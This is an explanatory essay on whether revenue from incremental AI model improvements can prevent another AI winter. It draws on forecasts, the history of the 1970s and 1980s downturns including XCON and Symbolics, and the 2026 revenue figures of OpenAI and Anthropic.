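# Does steady revenue from small AI improvements rule out another AI winter?

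## What the claim says and what would count as an AI winter

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence falls steeply and progress slows. AI researchers adapted the phrase from "nuclear winter" in the 1980s. Histories of the field usually count two, one from 1974 to 1980 and one from 1987 to 1993, and each followed promises of more than the technology of the time could do. Journalists use the term for the stage of a hype cycle when enthusiasm wanes and investment dries up (Goldman, 2025, *We’re not in an ‘AI winter’*).

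Some forecasters think another AI winter cannot happen. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, AI companies have had paying customers on a scale that no earlier AI firm had. On this view, a company can sell each small improvement to its model immediately and use the revenue to fund the next one, so funding no longer depends on faith in a distant result. The argument matters because many forecasts of capability, meaning what AI systems can do on tests or in real tasks, extend the past growth of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Compute costs money, so these forecasts assume that funding will continue.

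### The chain of reasoning

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, set out the reasoning in early 2026 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She describes a "flywheel" in which spending on compute yields stronger models, stronger models make better products that more people adopt, and adoption brings in revenue, which "funds the next wave of compute and innovation." Her evidence is that OpenAI's revenue tracked its available compute over three years. But revenue would also have tracked compute if investors had paid for the compute and customers had followed.

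Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already gone further in *Three Observations*. He wrote that spending buys continuous and predictable gains, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the value of added intelligence rises faster than exponentially. He concluded that there was "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future." Both executives work for a company that needs investors to accept this argument.

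The claim has four steps: a company can sell a small gain in capability immediately, the revenue pays for the next gain, investment therefore continues without interruption, and forecasters may therefore extend the trend. Each step depends on a further condition. Monetization, which means turning a capability into revenue from paying customers, fails if a rival gives the same capability away. Revenue pays for the next gain only if it matches the cost, and a company that spends more than it earns must get the rest from investors and lenders, who care about later profits. Wildeford reports in *AI is probably not a bubble* that OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024 on total spending of $9 billion, so its revenue covered a little under half. Extending the trend also assumes that each dollar keeps buying as much progress as before, and that no war, recession or new law cuts off funding for reasons unrelated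 to sales.

The claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, revenue rules out a winter, so the whole chain must hold in every year of the forecast, including recessions. In the weak version, revenue makes a winter less likely, or shorter and shallower, which can be true even if investment falls in some years. Only the strong version justifies forecasting a single unbroken line, so a forecaster who accepts the weak one should give a range of outcomes, some of them with a dip.

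Three terms from finance recur in the dispute. Run rate, or annualized revenue, is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year, usually the latest month's revenue times twelve. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above what it actually took in over the past year. According to figures that a reader collected under the forum post *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, OpenAI's run rate was $20 billion at the end of 2025, while its revenue for that whole year was $13.1 billion. Capital spending is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips, track or cable. A drawdown is the percentage fall from a peak to the following low.

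### Three events under one name

People use the word "winter" for a crash in share prices, a fall in investment and a slowdown in capability. These can happen together, as they are supposed to have done in the historical winters, and commentators often take one as proof of another. In recent cases, though, some have happened without the others.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 46 percent of its market value in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The spending Nvidia depends on had not collapsed with its shares. Four technology giants plan more than $740 billion of capital spending for the year, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Share prices reflect what investors expect of later years, so the fall may still prove a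 good forecast of a cut in spending, though it was not itself a cut. Shares also tend to swing much further than spending does. A commentator in The Jakarta Post (2026) paired a 4.5 percent drop in the boom with a fall of around 15 percent in the US stock market.

*Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026) described AI shares as "nosediving" that same autumn while the systems were improving quickly, and gave hardware engineering and chip design as examples of work that AI had recently become good at. Cahn invests in young technology companies, so he has reason to be optimistic about them. Still, he attributes the crash to unsustainable capital spending, with much of the money circulating among the same firms, which could happen however good the models are.

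Investment and capability have also moved in different directions. Grunewald (2023), in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, notes that corporate investment in AI appears to have fallen by 49 percent from 2014 to 2015. In 2015 the winning entry in ImageNet, the main image-recognition contest, cut the previous year's error rate by almost half. With self-driving cars, investment held up while capability lagged. Companies kept six of the 95 dated public promises about them in the database that 虎嗅网 describes. Yet funding for firms in the field passed $12 billion in 2021, which Grunewald notes was above the yearly average of the preceding decade.

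### How far investment must fall

Grunewald, who works on AI governance, argued that an AI winter must include a loss of funding as well as excitement. To make the definition checkable, he set the threshold at a drawdown of at least 50 percent in annual global AI investment. He put the probability of that happening by 2030 at 5 percent, though he jokingly acknowledged that an estimate in a blog post isn't very robust.

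In the comments he called his own definition "pretty inclusive (maybe too much so)". He could imagine investment halving and transformative AI still arriving within five years, or investment halving without the result looking much like a winter. He chose a generous definition to show that a winter was unlikely even on terms that favored his opponent, so his 5 percent is best read as an upper limit on the chance he gave to a winter of the old kind. Under this definition, the fall in investment from 2014 to 2015 would have counted as a winter had it been two points deeper, even though deep learning, the method behind today's systems, was on the rise. One reader thought the dot-com crash would probably meet the definition, although internet use kept growing, and put the chance of such a fall in AI investment above 30 percent. The two estimates may differ largely because he and the reader understood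 different things by "winter".

Whether a downturn counts as a winter also depends on which investment is counted. 虎嗅网 found that funding for companies that automate office work fell by 86 percent in two years, and for computer vision by 67 percent, while private investment in AI as a whole never stayed halved for long. This was a winter for an engineer at a computer-vision company, but across the field investors were moving from one theme to the next.

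The 50 percent line is in one respect too strict for forecasting, because a plateau that no one would call a winter can make an extrapolated trend as wrong as a crash would. Suppose a forecast has investment doubling every year. If investment stays level instead, it will be half the forecast amount after one year and a quarter after two, with a drawdown of zero.

### Who expects a fall, and why

Grunewald was answering William Eden, an investor who had forecast a winter. Eden thought AI systems were too unreliable, would not get much better because hardware was nearing its limits, and would not earn enough. He thought the parts of the economy that can tolerate answers that are right 99 percent of the time produce little of the value. Grunewald replied that in many complex tasks a mistake does little harm, and that people were already using chatbots eagerly without any safeguards. He also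 expected hardware performance to keep rising in other ways even if transistors stopped shrinking.

He compared the cost of running ChatGPT with its subscription price. An outside estimate put the hardware cost at $700,000 a day, which for 13 million daily users is about $1.60 per user per month, against a subscription price of $20. The calculation includes users who pay nothing, and it leaves out the cost of training the next model, which customers must cover for the steady-revenue claim to hold. He thought the earlier winters came above all from a failure to produce impressive results, and that a new one would most likely come if AI systems stopped becoming more useful. He also allowed that harsh regulation, a spectacular accident, war between great powers or a deep recession could cause one.

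Wildeford, a highly ranked forecaster writing in late 2025, relies more on sales. OpenAI's run rate rose from $200 million in March 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. New data centers were filling with work as soon as they opened, and the largest cloud companies could pay for theirs out of existing profits. He still saw a serious danger in the timing, because capabilities must improve fast enough to bring in returns before the debts fall due. He gave roughly a 30 percent chance to an AI-driven market correction within three years, with AI-heavy shares falling more than 20 percent. He thought the likeliest path, at about 55 percent, was that OpenAI would renegotiate some of its commitments and raise money on worse terms while progress continued. About a year later, Nvidia's shares fell by more than twice his threshold. That counts against the path he thought likeliest, but it doesn't weaken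 his argument about demand, since he had not forecast a halving in investment.

In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) forecast a large reduction in AI investment and a crash in AI shares, both lasting at least three months, by August 2029. He put the probability at 80 percent or more in August 2024 and at 90 percent or more that October, the figure people tend to remember. He returned to 80 percent in November, then dropped to 40 percent in February 2025 after concluding that he had underrated technology leaders' influence on the new US administration. Three more revisions took him to 70 percent by mid-March. Swings this large within five months suggest that he was adjusting his forecast fairly closely to the news, so his reasons deserve more weight than any single figure.

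Those reasons concern profit. The leading labs were losing money on products that rivals could copy and undercut, and Microsoft was canceling some data center plans. In a recession, many customers might drop a subscription that had nearly free substitutes. He also listed three points against his own forecast: the US government's public commitment to leading in AI, the size of the military budget, and the chance that researchers would find a much cheaper kind of model.

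He then bet on a version of the forecast. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he agreed to pay a trader named Marcus $5,000 if no crash came by the end of 2026, and to receive $25,000 if one did. The odds imply a one-in-six chance of a crash (5 divided by 30). Remmelt put his chance of winning at about a quarter, and Marcus put it at about 4 percent. Marcus made the steady-revenue claim, arguing that AI products have found their market, that they will improve gradually, and that users will go on paying. Because he still allowed for a small chance of a crash, he holds the weak version of the claim, though with great confidence.

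Marcus and Remmelt defined a crash by three criteria based on the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data center business, and two of the three had to be met. By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed their revenue thresholds for that year, so Remmelt could no longer win the bet. Marcus was right about revenue. But Remmelt had said from the start that a crash would most plausibly come in investment, while subscription income largely held up, and the bet did not test that.

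Some economists expect a bust because they think investors have misjudged how much the technology is worth. Hanson's 2016 essay *This AI boom will also bust* compared machine learning to an improvement in pipes. Making every pipe cheaper would bring enormous gains, but an improvement that helped only the very largest pipes would produce striking demonstrations and modest total gains, since most of the value of pipes lies in small ones. Hanson thought machine learning was like the improvement to large pipes, because most firms that wanted it needed only simple statistics on tidier data. He also thought that firms adopting it because it was fashionable would often end up worse off. He wrote that the boom must soon bust to the extent that it rested on hopes of remaking the economy within two decades.

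No general bust came soon afterward. The chatbots that followed also fit the analogy badly, because more than a billion people use OpenAI's free service, largely for small jobs. Hanson's point about fashion has held up better. In *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, Stringham (2026), who helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, still sees budgets driven by press releases and the fear of falling behind. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, Storm (2025) makes a newer, blunter argument that the strategy of adding ever more data and chips must fail, and that the data center bubble, with $5 trillion of planned investment from 2026 to 2030, will pop.

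Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects very fast progress, but he also expects "a bit of an AI winter" if AI has not radically transformed the economy by about 2030. The largest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $5 million. Spending on the largest run then rose roughly 300-fold in five years, to something over $1 billion. The same rise again would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, which he thinks technology companies could not afford. Growth in spending would have to slow even if customers paid for every improvement, because revenue would have to rise about 300-fold in five years to keep pace. By "winter" he means at least a slowdown in progress, and spending that levels off at a very high figure would score zero on Grunewald's scale. In an interview recorded in September 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he gave a long plateau a 10 to 20 percent chance.

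### Odds from markets and surveys

Polymarket, a betting site, offers a contract on whether the "AI bubble" will burst. Its terms, reproduced in Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?*, require at least three events from a list. The list includes Nvidia's share price closing 50 percent below its all-time high, a 40 percent fall in a fund of chipmakers' shares, the bankruptcy of OpenAI or Anthropic, and a drop to $1.00 in the rental price of the H100, an Nvidia chip. In late July 2026, before the autumn slump, the contract's price implied a 22 percent chance of a burst by the end of the year, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. That price is weak evidence even for July, because traders had put only about $2,500 into the contract and the price had jumped 5.4 points in a day. The listed events concern prices and individual companies, so the contract could pay out in a year when capital spending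 rose.

In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, gave a 70 percent chance that the top two AI labs would pass a revenue run rate of $1 trillion in 2030, though only nine people had answered. The forecast covers only revenue, so it is compatible with Remmelt's scenario, in which investors leave even though customers stay.

Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers dealt more directly with investment. Stringham reports that a record net 38 percent said companies were overinvesting in AI, and 52 percent expected a leading AI infrastructure provider to announce a spending cut within six months. The question, as reported, didn't specify the size of the cut, so one company trimming its budget by a few percent would count.

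## What AI products earned before the winters of the 1970s and 1980s

The AI field sold very little before the winter of the 1970s, but sales did not prevent the winter of the 1980s. Before that second winter, companies were buying AI systems and saving money with them, and one supplier took in more than $100 million a year.

### Governments paid for the first boom

In the 1960s AI was a research subject, and governments paid for most of it. In the United States the main sponsor was ARPA, the military research agency later renamed DARPA. In Britain it was the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science. Computer manufacturers also spent considerable sums on chess programs, largely as advertising, since a machine that could beat strong players would help to sell computers.

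By 1972 the council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy them an American computer. John McCarthy wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help deciding on these requests. It turned to James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who had never worked on AI and spent two months on the subject.

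The *Lighthill Report* (1973) sorted AI research into three parts. The first, advanced automation, aimed to replace people in specific tasks, such as reading printed text. The second used computers to model the brain and nervous system. The third, which Lighthill called a bridge between the other two, built robots and programs that imitated human abilities in small artificial worlds, such as a table top with colored blocks. He thought automation and brain modeling had respectable records, though weaker than their practitioners had promised, and that the bridge had failed.

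His main explanation was the "combinatorial explosion". The number of ways to combine facts grows far faster than the number of facts, so a method that works on a few blocks fails on a real problem. Programs avoided this only when their makers built in detailed human knowledge of one subject. After 25 years of work, chess programs played like good club amateurs.

Lighthill also compared AI with the products it was meant to replace. Regulators had accepted that an automatic landing system for aircraft, built with ordinary control engineering, would fail less than once in ten million landings. A British firm was selling image-analysis machines with great success, and these also used conventional programs. Speech recognition and machine translation had cost large sums and produced little of use. The only clear commercial benefit he found was an indirect one, that programmers everywhere had adopted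 languages first written for AI.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied in the same volume that the middle category was basic research with its own aims, and that the other two categories could hardly flourish without it. The funders sided with Lighthill. The editors of the online edition of Lighthill's report describe a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale, but the next major effort began only after a review meeting in September 1982, which led to the AI part of the government's Alvey Programme.

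In *A Brief History of AI*, Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) trace the US cuts to a critical government report of 1966 as well as to Lighthill's report. DARPA, which had made large grants during the 1960s, began to demand timelines and a list of what each project would deliver. Their account is loose in places. They say the two reports mainly targeted neural networks, but Lighthill's harshest criticism fell on robots and the 1966 report concerned machine translation. They put the whole AI industry at a few million dollars as late as 1980, which supports the premise that AI had almost no other income when public sponsors lost patience in the first winter.

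### How an expert system works, and what XCON saved

The next boom was in expert systems, which were based on Lighthill's observation that programs work when people supply detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. To build an expert system, programmers interview people who do the job and write a list of if-then rules, which a general program called the interpreter applies.

The best-known example, XCON, checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose among hundreds of components, so most of its systems were one of a kind. Staff had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part would go. Digital had failed several times to automate this with ordinary programs. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University offered to build an expert system for the task. The manager in charge would not pay until he had seen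 a prototype.

McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, translated one of the rules into English. Roughly, if the program is placing modules in a cabinet, the next module connects terminals and has no panel space yet, and there are enough free slots of the right type, then the program checks the panel space. The interpreter keeps the customer's order and the unfinished layout in a working memory. On each cycle it compares all the rules with that memory and carries out one whose conditions hold, choosing the more specific if two apply. The action changes the memory, so different rules apply, and the cycle repeats until the layout is complete. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

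The XCON prototype had about 250 rules. McDermott showed its output to Digital's experts and wrote new rules to fix the errors they found. Within five months it had 750 rules, because the special cases needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. In a trial on 50 orders, it made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and Digital put it into regular use in January 1980. The work had taken less than one person-year.

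According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which companies could judge the technology. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts Digital's savings at $25 million a year, and XCON's output by 1986 at 80,000 orders processed with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. Toosi and colleagues credit it with $40 million of extra revenue in nearly four years, or about $10 million a year. The estimates may cover different years, and savings are not the same as added revenue, but even the lower one is a large return on a program that cost so little to build. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry veteran recalls a man from United Airlines saying at a 1984 conference that an in-house pricing system was bringing in over $100 million a year. The veteran assumed the man had misspoken, but others in the room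 took him seriously.

These gains went to the companies that used the systems, and AI suppliers received little of them. Digital built more expert systems, and how it funded them is relevant to whether each small improvement can fund the next. It gave one group of four specialists two years of funding, after which they had to support themselves by working for other departments. According to Polit's insider account, *R1 And Beyond*, this arrangement favored short projects with quick results over longer ones that could have supported many applications. Digital later set up a central AI organization, partly to make its researchers less dependent on other departments' budgets.

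### What the suppliers sold

A company that wanted its own XCON usually bought a tool, a package with the interpreter already written and the rules left for the customer to fill in. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated what American tool vendors earned, in millions of dollars:

| Source of income | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | 11 | 6.5 |
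| Mid-sized tools for PCs and workstations | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| Mainframe tools | 11 | 22 |
| Tools written in Lisp | 20 | 22.5 |
| Tools for one type of problem | 3 | 6 |
| Consulting | 20.3 | 24.2 |
| Total | 87.8 | 104.7 |

The newsletter's editors called their method "less than scientific", and the figures from a rival research firm, Ovum, were about twice as high. Still, by these estimates income grew 19 percent in 1989, two years into what histories count as the second AI winter, though the trade had expected faster growth. Vendors sold about 4,500 mid-sized tools that year, when the editors had forecast 7,000, and 237 mainframe tools, when they had forecast 400. Several vendors had already gone out of business in 1987 and 1988. Toosi and colleagues put the whole AI industry at billions of dollars by the late 1980s, but their figure includes robots, vision systems and specialized hardware.

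The collapse that people remember was in sales of computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Ordinary computers of the 1970s ran Lisp badly. On the PDP-10, a Digital machine common in AI laboratories, a Lisp program could reach only about 262,000 memory locations, too few for a large expert system. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore designed a computer for Lisp. In *Symbolics, Inc*, Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues give the example of a short mathematical function that took 576 bits of machine code on the PDP-10 and 160 on the new design.

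Twenty-one people, most of them from that laboratory, founded Symbolics in 1980, and it became the leading seller of Lisp machines. Its product revenue fell 45 percent in two years, from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Revenue from services, mainly training and consulting, doubled over the same period, from $12.6 million to $25.5 million, so total revenue fell less, by 29 percent. The company lost more than $25 million in fiscal 1987 and filed for bankruptcy a few years later.

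### Why paying customers did not prevent the collapse

The trouble began with the cost of keeping a system correct. XCON's rules went out of date each time Digital brought out a new component. Wright (1993) reports that Digital estimated 40 to 50 percent of the system's product knowledge changed every year, and that by some counts XCON had as many as 6,000 rules. If the changes fell evenly across the rules, programmers had to revise 2,400 to 3,000 of them a year just to keep the system current. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. A firm that bought a tool for a few thousand dollars also had to keep paying staff to maintain the system. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company then created a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship to train more people for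 such work.

That effort was also hard to reuse elsewhere. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain that practical systems mostly used "canned problem-solving tactics", because programs that reasoned from first principles were too slow for large real problems. Such a system could not handle situations its rules didn't cover. McDermott was lucky to have begun with one of Digital's newer computers, the VAX-11/780, which had about 400 components. He thought the company would probably never have adopted XCON had he started with the older PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many. Rules about Digital's cabinets were also useless to an insurer. Cutter Information Corp. reported that early vendors who tried to sell finished expert systems off the shelf failed. Vendors could sell tools to many customers, but each customer then had to do the expensive work of building its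 own system, and an improvement at one firm did not help the others.

Meanwhile, cheaper machines caught up with the specialized ones. Sun and other makers sold general-purpose workstations, and programmers found ways to run Lisp on them well enough for most purposes. By early 1990, one company's version of Lisp ran on computers from Digital, IBM, Sun, Hewlett-Packard and others. Customers also wanted many employees to use one system at once, which required a mainframe, and income from mainframe tools doubled in 1989. So the technology kept improving and customers kept paying, but they paid Sun, IBM and the tool maker Aion instead of Symbolics.

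Graylin and colleagues blame Symbolics itself for much of its decline. Its managers and engineers could not agree on what business they were in, and the company tried to make everything from chips to email software. That may explain why its decline was so steep, but its competitors had trouble too. Lisp Machine Inc., which came from the same laboratory, went bankrupt. Texas Instruments, which also sold Lisp machines, lost money on its AI and industrial automation business in 1987, partly because a major customer had failed. Tech Monitor presumed that the customer was Lisp Machine Inc.

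Finally, some of the paying customers were governments. The second boom had brought public money back on a larger scale. Japan began a ten-year plan worth more than $1.3 billion, Britain started the Alvey Programme, and DARPA funded expert-system projects as part of the "Star Wars" plan to shoot down missiles from space. DARPA had also paid for the rule language in which McDermott wrote XCON. Cutter Information Corp. estimated that defense and other government agencies still accounted for 24 percent of expert-system use in 1989. Graylin and colleagues write that many Star Wars projects used Symbolics machines, and that part of the company's fall in sales coincided with the end of the program. Star Wars continued in name until 1993, so the loss can only have come from cuts within it. Graylin and colleagues do not say how much of the fall it explains. But a vendor whose customers depended on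 defense contracts was exposed to the kind of government funding cuts that had ended the first boom.

### What survived

Users fared much better than suppliers. In early 1990, Cutter Information Corp. counted several hundred larger expert systems and several thousand smaller ones in working use, for tasks such as help desks and equipment repair. It declared that "the AI winter is over" and predicted that people would soon stop saying "expert systems". The declaration was premature, since Toosi and colleagues date the end of the winter to the mid-1990s, and it came from a newsletter whose readers worked in the business. The name did fall out of use, though, and programmers now call the core of such a tool a rules engine and treat it as ordinary software.

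Researchers also changed their labels. Toosi and colleagues note that many avoided the term "AI" and called their work "informatics" or "analytics". Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, describe a later example. Many researchers worked on the Semantic Web, an attempt to give web pages a structure that programs could reason about, between 2000 and 2010. It grew directly out of 1980s AI, but the standard classification of computer science lists it under information systems, and histories of AI usually show 2000–2010 as a winter. Work on neural networks also continued during the second winter, when several groups took up backpropagation, the training method behind today's models. Counts of "AI" funding and papers therefore exaggerate how much the work shrank.

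### How far the comparison holds

A defender of the revenue argument can answer that these sales were small, came mostly from trial projects, and did not grow with each improvement.

AI revenues in the 1980s were small. All the American AI tool vendors together took in about $105 million in 1989, while OpenAI alone took in $13.1 billion in 2025, about 125 times as much before adjusting for inflation. But a supplier's safety depends on its revenue relative to its spending, and by that measure the older industry compares well. In 1987, a bad year for Symbolics, the company's loss was about a quarter of its revenue, while OpenAI's loss in 2024 was larger than its revenue.

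Many purchases of AI tools were trials. Schools and individuals who wanted to experiment bought most of the small tools, and companies often bought one or two mainframe copies while their staff learned on personal computers. XCON was more than a trial, since it configured almost every system that Digital sold, but it was still a burden to maintain.

The best part of the reply is its claim that revenue did not grow as products improved. A customer bought a Lisp machine once and could use it for years, and a better XCON saved Digital more money but did not increase anyone's sales. Popularity did not guarantee income either. Paperback Software doubled its sales of VP-Expert, the leading small tool, in 1989, but the list price was only $249, often discounted, and total income from small tools fell by two-fifths. Mainframe tools are the exception, because a real improvement to them did bring in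 more money.

Today's AI products differ in kind from the earlier ones in two ways. A current model serves lawyers, programmers and students alike, so its maker can improve it once and sell the improvement to all of them, whereas each expert system needed its own rules. Customers also now pay by the month or by use, so revenue can rise as soon as the product gets better. Total revenue, the share of customers who are only experimenting and the share of sales to government differ only in degree, and each could return toward its earlier level in a bad year.

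Cheaper substitutes may threaten today's AI products as much as they did Lisp machines. Buyers left Symbolics because they had found cheaper machines that were good enough, not because they had given up on AI. A model that serves everyone can lose customers in the same way. Monthly payment even makes leaving easier, because a subscriber can move to a cheaper rival next month, while a company that had bought a Lisp machine had already paid for it.

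## How better models turn into revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic, the market leaders in AI models, have increased their sales far faster than any vendor of expert systems did. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a post in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, adds the two companies' revenue run rates together. The combined figure is more useful than Anthropic's alone, because part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with its larger rival. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Over the whole period, it grew at least 42-fold in under three years. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double their sales in a year.

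Most forecasters expected less. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, thought the two companies would reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress, had the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast, that the leading labs would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high, and revenue is the only subject on which he thinks he may have been too optimistic.

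Eden's prediction that AI would not earn enough has therefore held up poorly. The steady-revenue claim is stricter because it requires successive small improvements to bring in money, but revenue that triples every year could also come from a few large improvements.

### Progress and diffusion

Revenue can grow through progress, when a better model does work that no model could do before, or through diffusion, when more people use an existing capability or current users use it more often. Growth from diffusion eventually stops.

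Suppose a model is good enough to be worth buying for 1,000 firms. Fifty buy it in the first year, and the number of buyers doubles each year until it reaches 800. Only 200 firms then remain, so the number of buyers can grow by at most 25 percent the next year. Existing customers can still find more work for the model, but only until it does every task it is good at. A better model might be worth buying for 5,000 firms, and growth could then continue. You and Bye think the future of AI revenue depends partly on whether each new level of capability starts a new round of growth like this one or the market for advanced AI as a whole fills up.

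Diffusion can also hide a halt in progress. If models had stopped improving in August 2026, You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly have kept growing for a while. Even if models stop improving in August 2027, You and Bye expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, provided the two companies have passed $300 billion in annual revenue by then. Investors who treat rising sales as proof of continuing progress could therefore be wrong for a year or more before the accounts show it.

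Anthropic charges for most usage by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes, but it does not publish how many tokens it processes for customers. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much of its growth came from heavier use and how much from customers choosing more expensive models. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) argues that US regulators should require token figures, as they already require oil producers to report barrels and prices.

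The best available clue is the age of the models that customers pay for. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, and concludes that new models seem to be the key to growth. New models clearly help to keep customers, but a customer who was content with the old model will usually move to the new one anyway, so the 80 percent includes a lot of revenue that Anthropic would have earned without any improvement.

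The use of AI for work outside programming is at an earlier stage. People who use Anthropic's business plan for something other than coding bring in under $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). These users may have barely begun to adopt what the models can already do, in which case revenue can grow for years without further progress. Or the models may not yet be good enough for these users' work, in which case revenue will stay low until a better model arrives.

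### Why revenue jumps at thresholds

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, earned the company tens of millions of dollars a year at most. ChatGPT and GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, raised OpenAI's annual revenue run rate to $1 billion in 2023, more than a tenfold increase, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, crossed a similar threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's run rate had already risen from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and it more than tripled again in the first three months of 2026.

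An AI agent might become useful only once its success rate passes a threshold. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to do a task by hand and 20 minutes to check an agent's attempt, and does the task by hand whenever the attempt fails. If the agent succeeds 30 percent of the time, using it takes 62 minutes on average (20 for checking, plus 70 percent of 60), which is longer than doing the task by hand. At 50 percent the average falls to 50 minutes, and at 90 percent to 26. This programmer therefore gains nothing when the agent improves from 10 to 30 percent, but has a reason to buy it once it reaches 50 percent.

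The best argument for steady revenue comes from the same calculation. Checking takes longer in some jobs than in others, so each kind of work becomes worth handing over at a different level of reliability. If those levels are spread out enough, each small gain in reliability makes a few more jobs worth handing over, and total revenue rises smoothly even though each buyer's decision is abrupt. Coding seems to have been different because a lot of valuable work became worth handing over at about the same time.

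A small gain can be enough to cross a threshold. ChatGPT ran on a moderately improved relative of GPT-3, and much of what was new was that anyone could talk to it in a browser. So the size of an improvement is a poor guide to how much revenue it will bring.

You and Bye leave open how many thresholds lie ahead. Their candidates are agents that can carry out large projects and agents that automate office work beyond coding. They also see a reason to expect a slowdown at some point, because if revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the current world economy in about six years. Either growth slows before then or AI will have transformed the whole economy.

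### The quarterly results of 2026

Anthropic's prospectus, published before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, gave outsiders their first detailed accounts of a leading AI company. The first version left out third-quarter results, which Anthropic added on November 2 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from leaks. The figures below are in billions of dollars. An operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business.

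| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | −1.7 | 5.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | +1.0 | 6.7 |
| Third | 17.0 | −0.6 | about 10 |

Anthropic brought in more revenue in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it brought in $4.6 billion. Its widely reported $104 billion net loss is a poor measure of the business. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that $94.3 billion of the loss comes mainly from notes that investors could exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed those investors became more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though the company pays no cash.

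OpenAI's first two figures come from Wheatley (2026), *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. The third is calculated using the 50 percent growth between the second and third quarters that Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

Neither company grew evenly. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Collins (2026) points out in *Anthropic, First Read* that the third quarter was also the first in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before, $5.4 billion compared with $6.9 billion. OpenAI grew only 18 percent in the second quarter, when Anthropic was growing fastest, and then about 50 percent in the third.

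Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that Anthropic's growth slowed because demand for its coding agent, Claude Code, is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead blames a run of weak models. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, which would be hard to explain if the market were saturated. Saturation would be worse for the claim that small improvements bring steady revenue, but Mowshowitz's explanation is also a problem for it, because growth slowed despite three modest updates in a row of the kind the claim relies on.

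OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 in the autumn, but its run rate at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that this was about 20 percent below the company's own expectations. OpenAI must therefore have expected about $62 billion, or 25 percent growth in two months. The report attributes the shortfall partly to the model's poor reception. One early tester advised programmers to use Anthropic's Opus 5.5 instead, though he was very impressed by GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer.

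Two months is a short time, and OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing fast. Still, this is the clearest recent case of a company releasing an improved model without earning more money.

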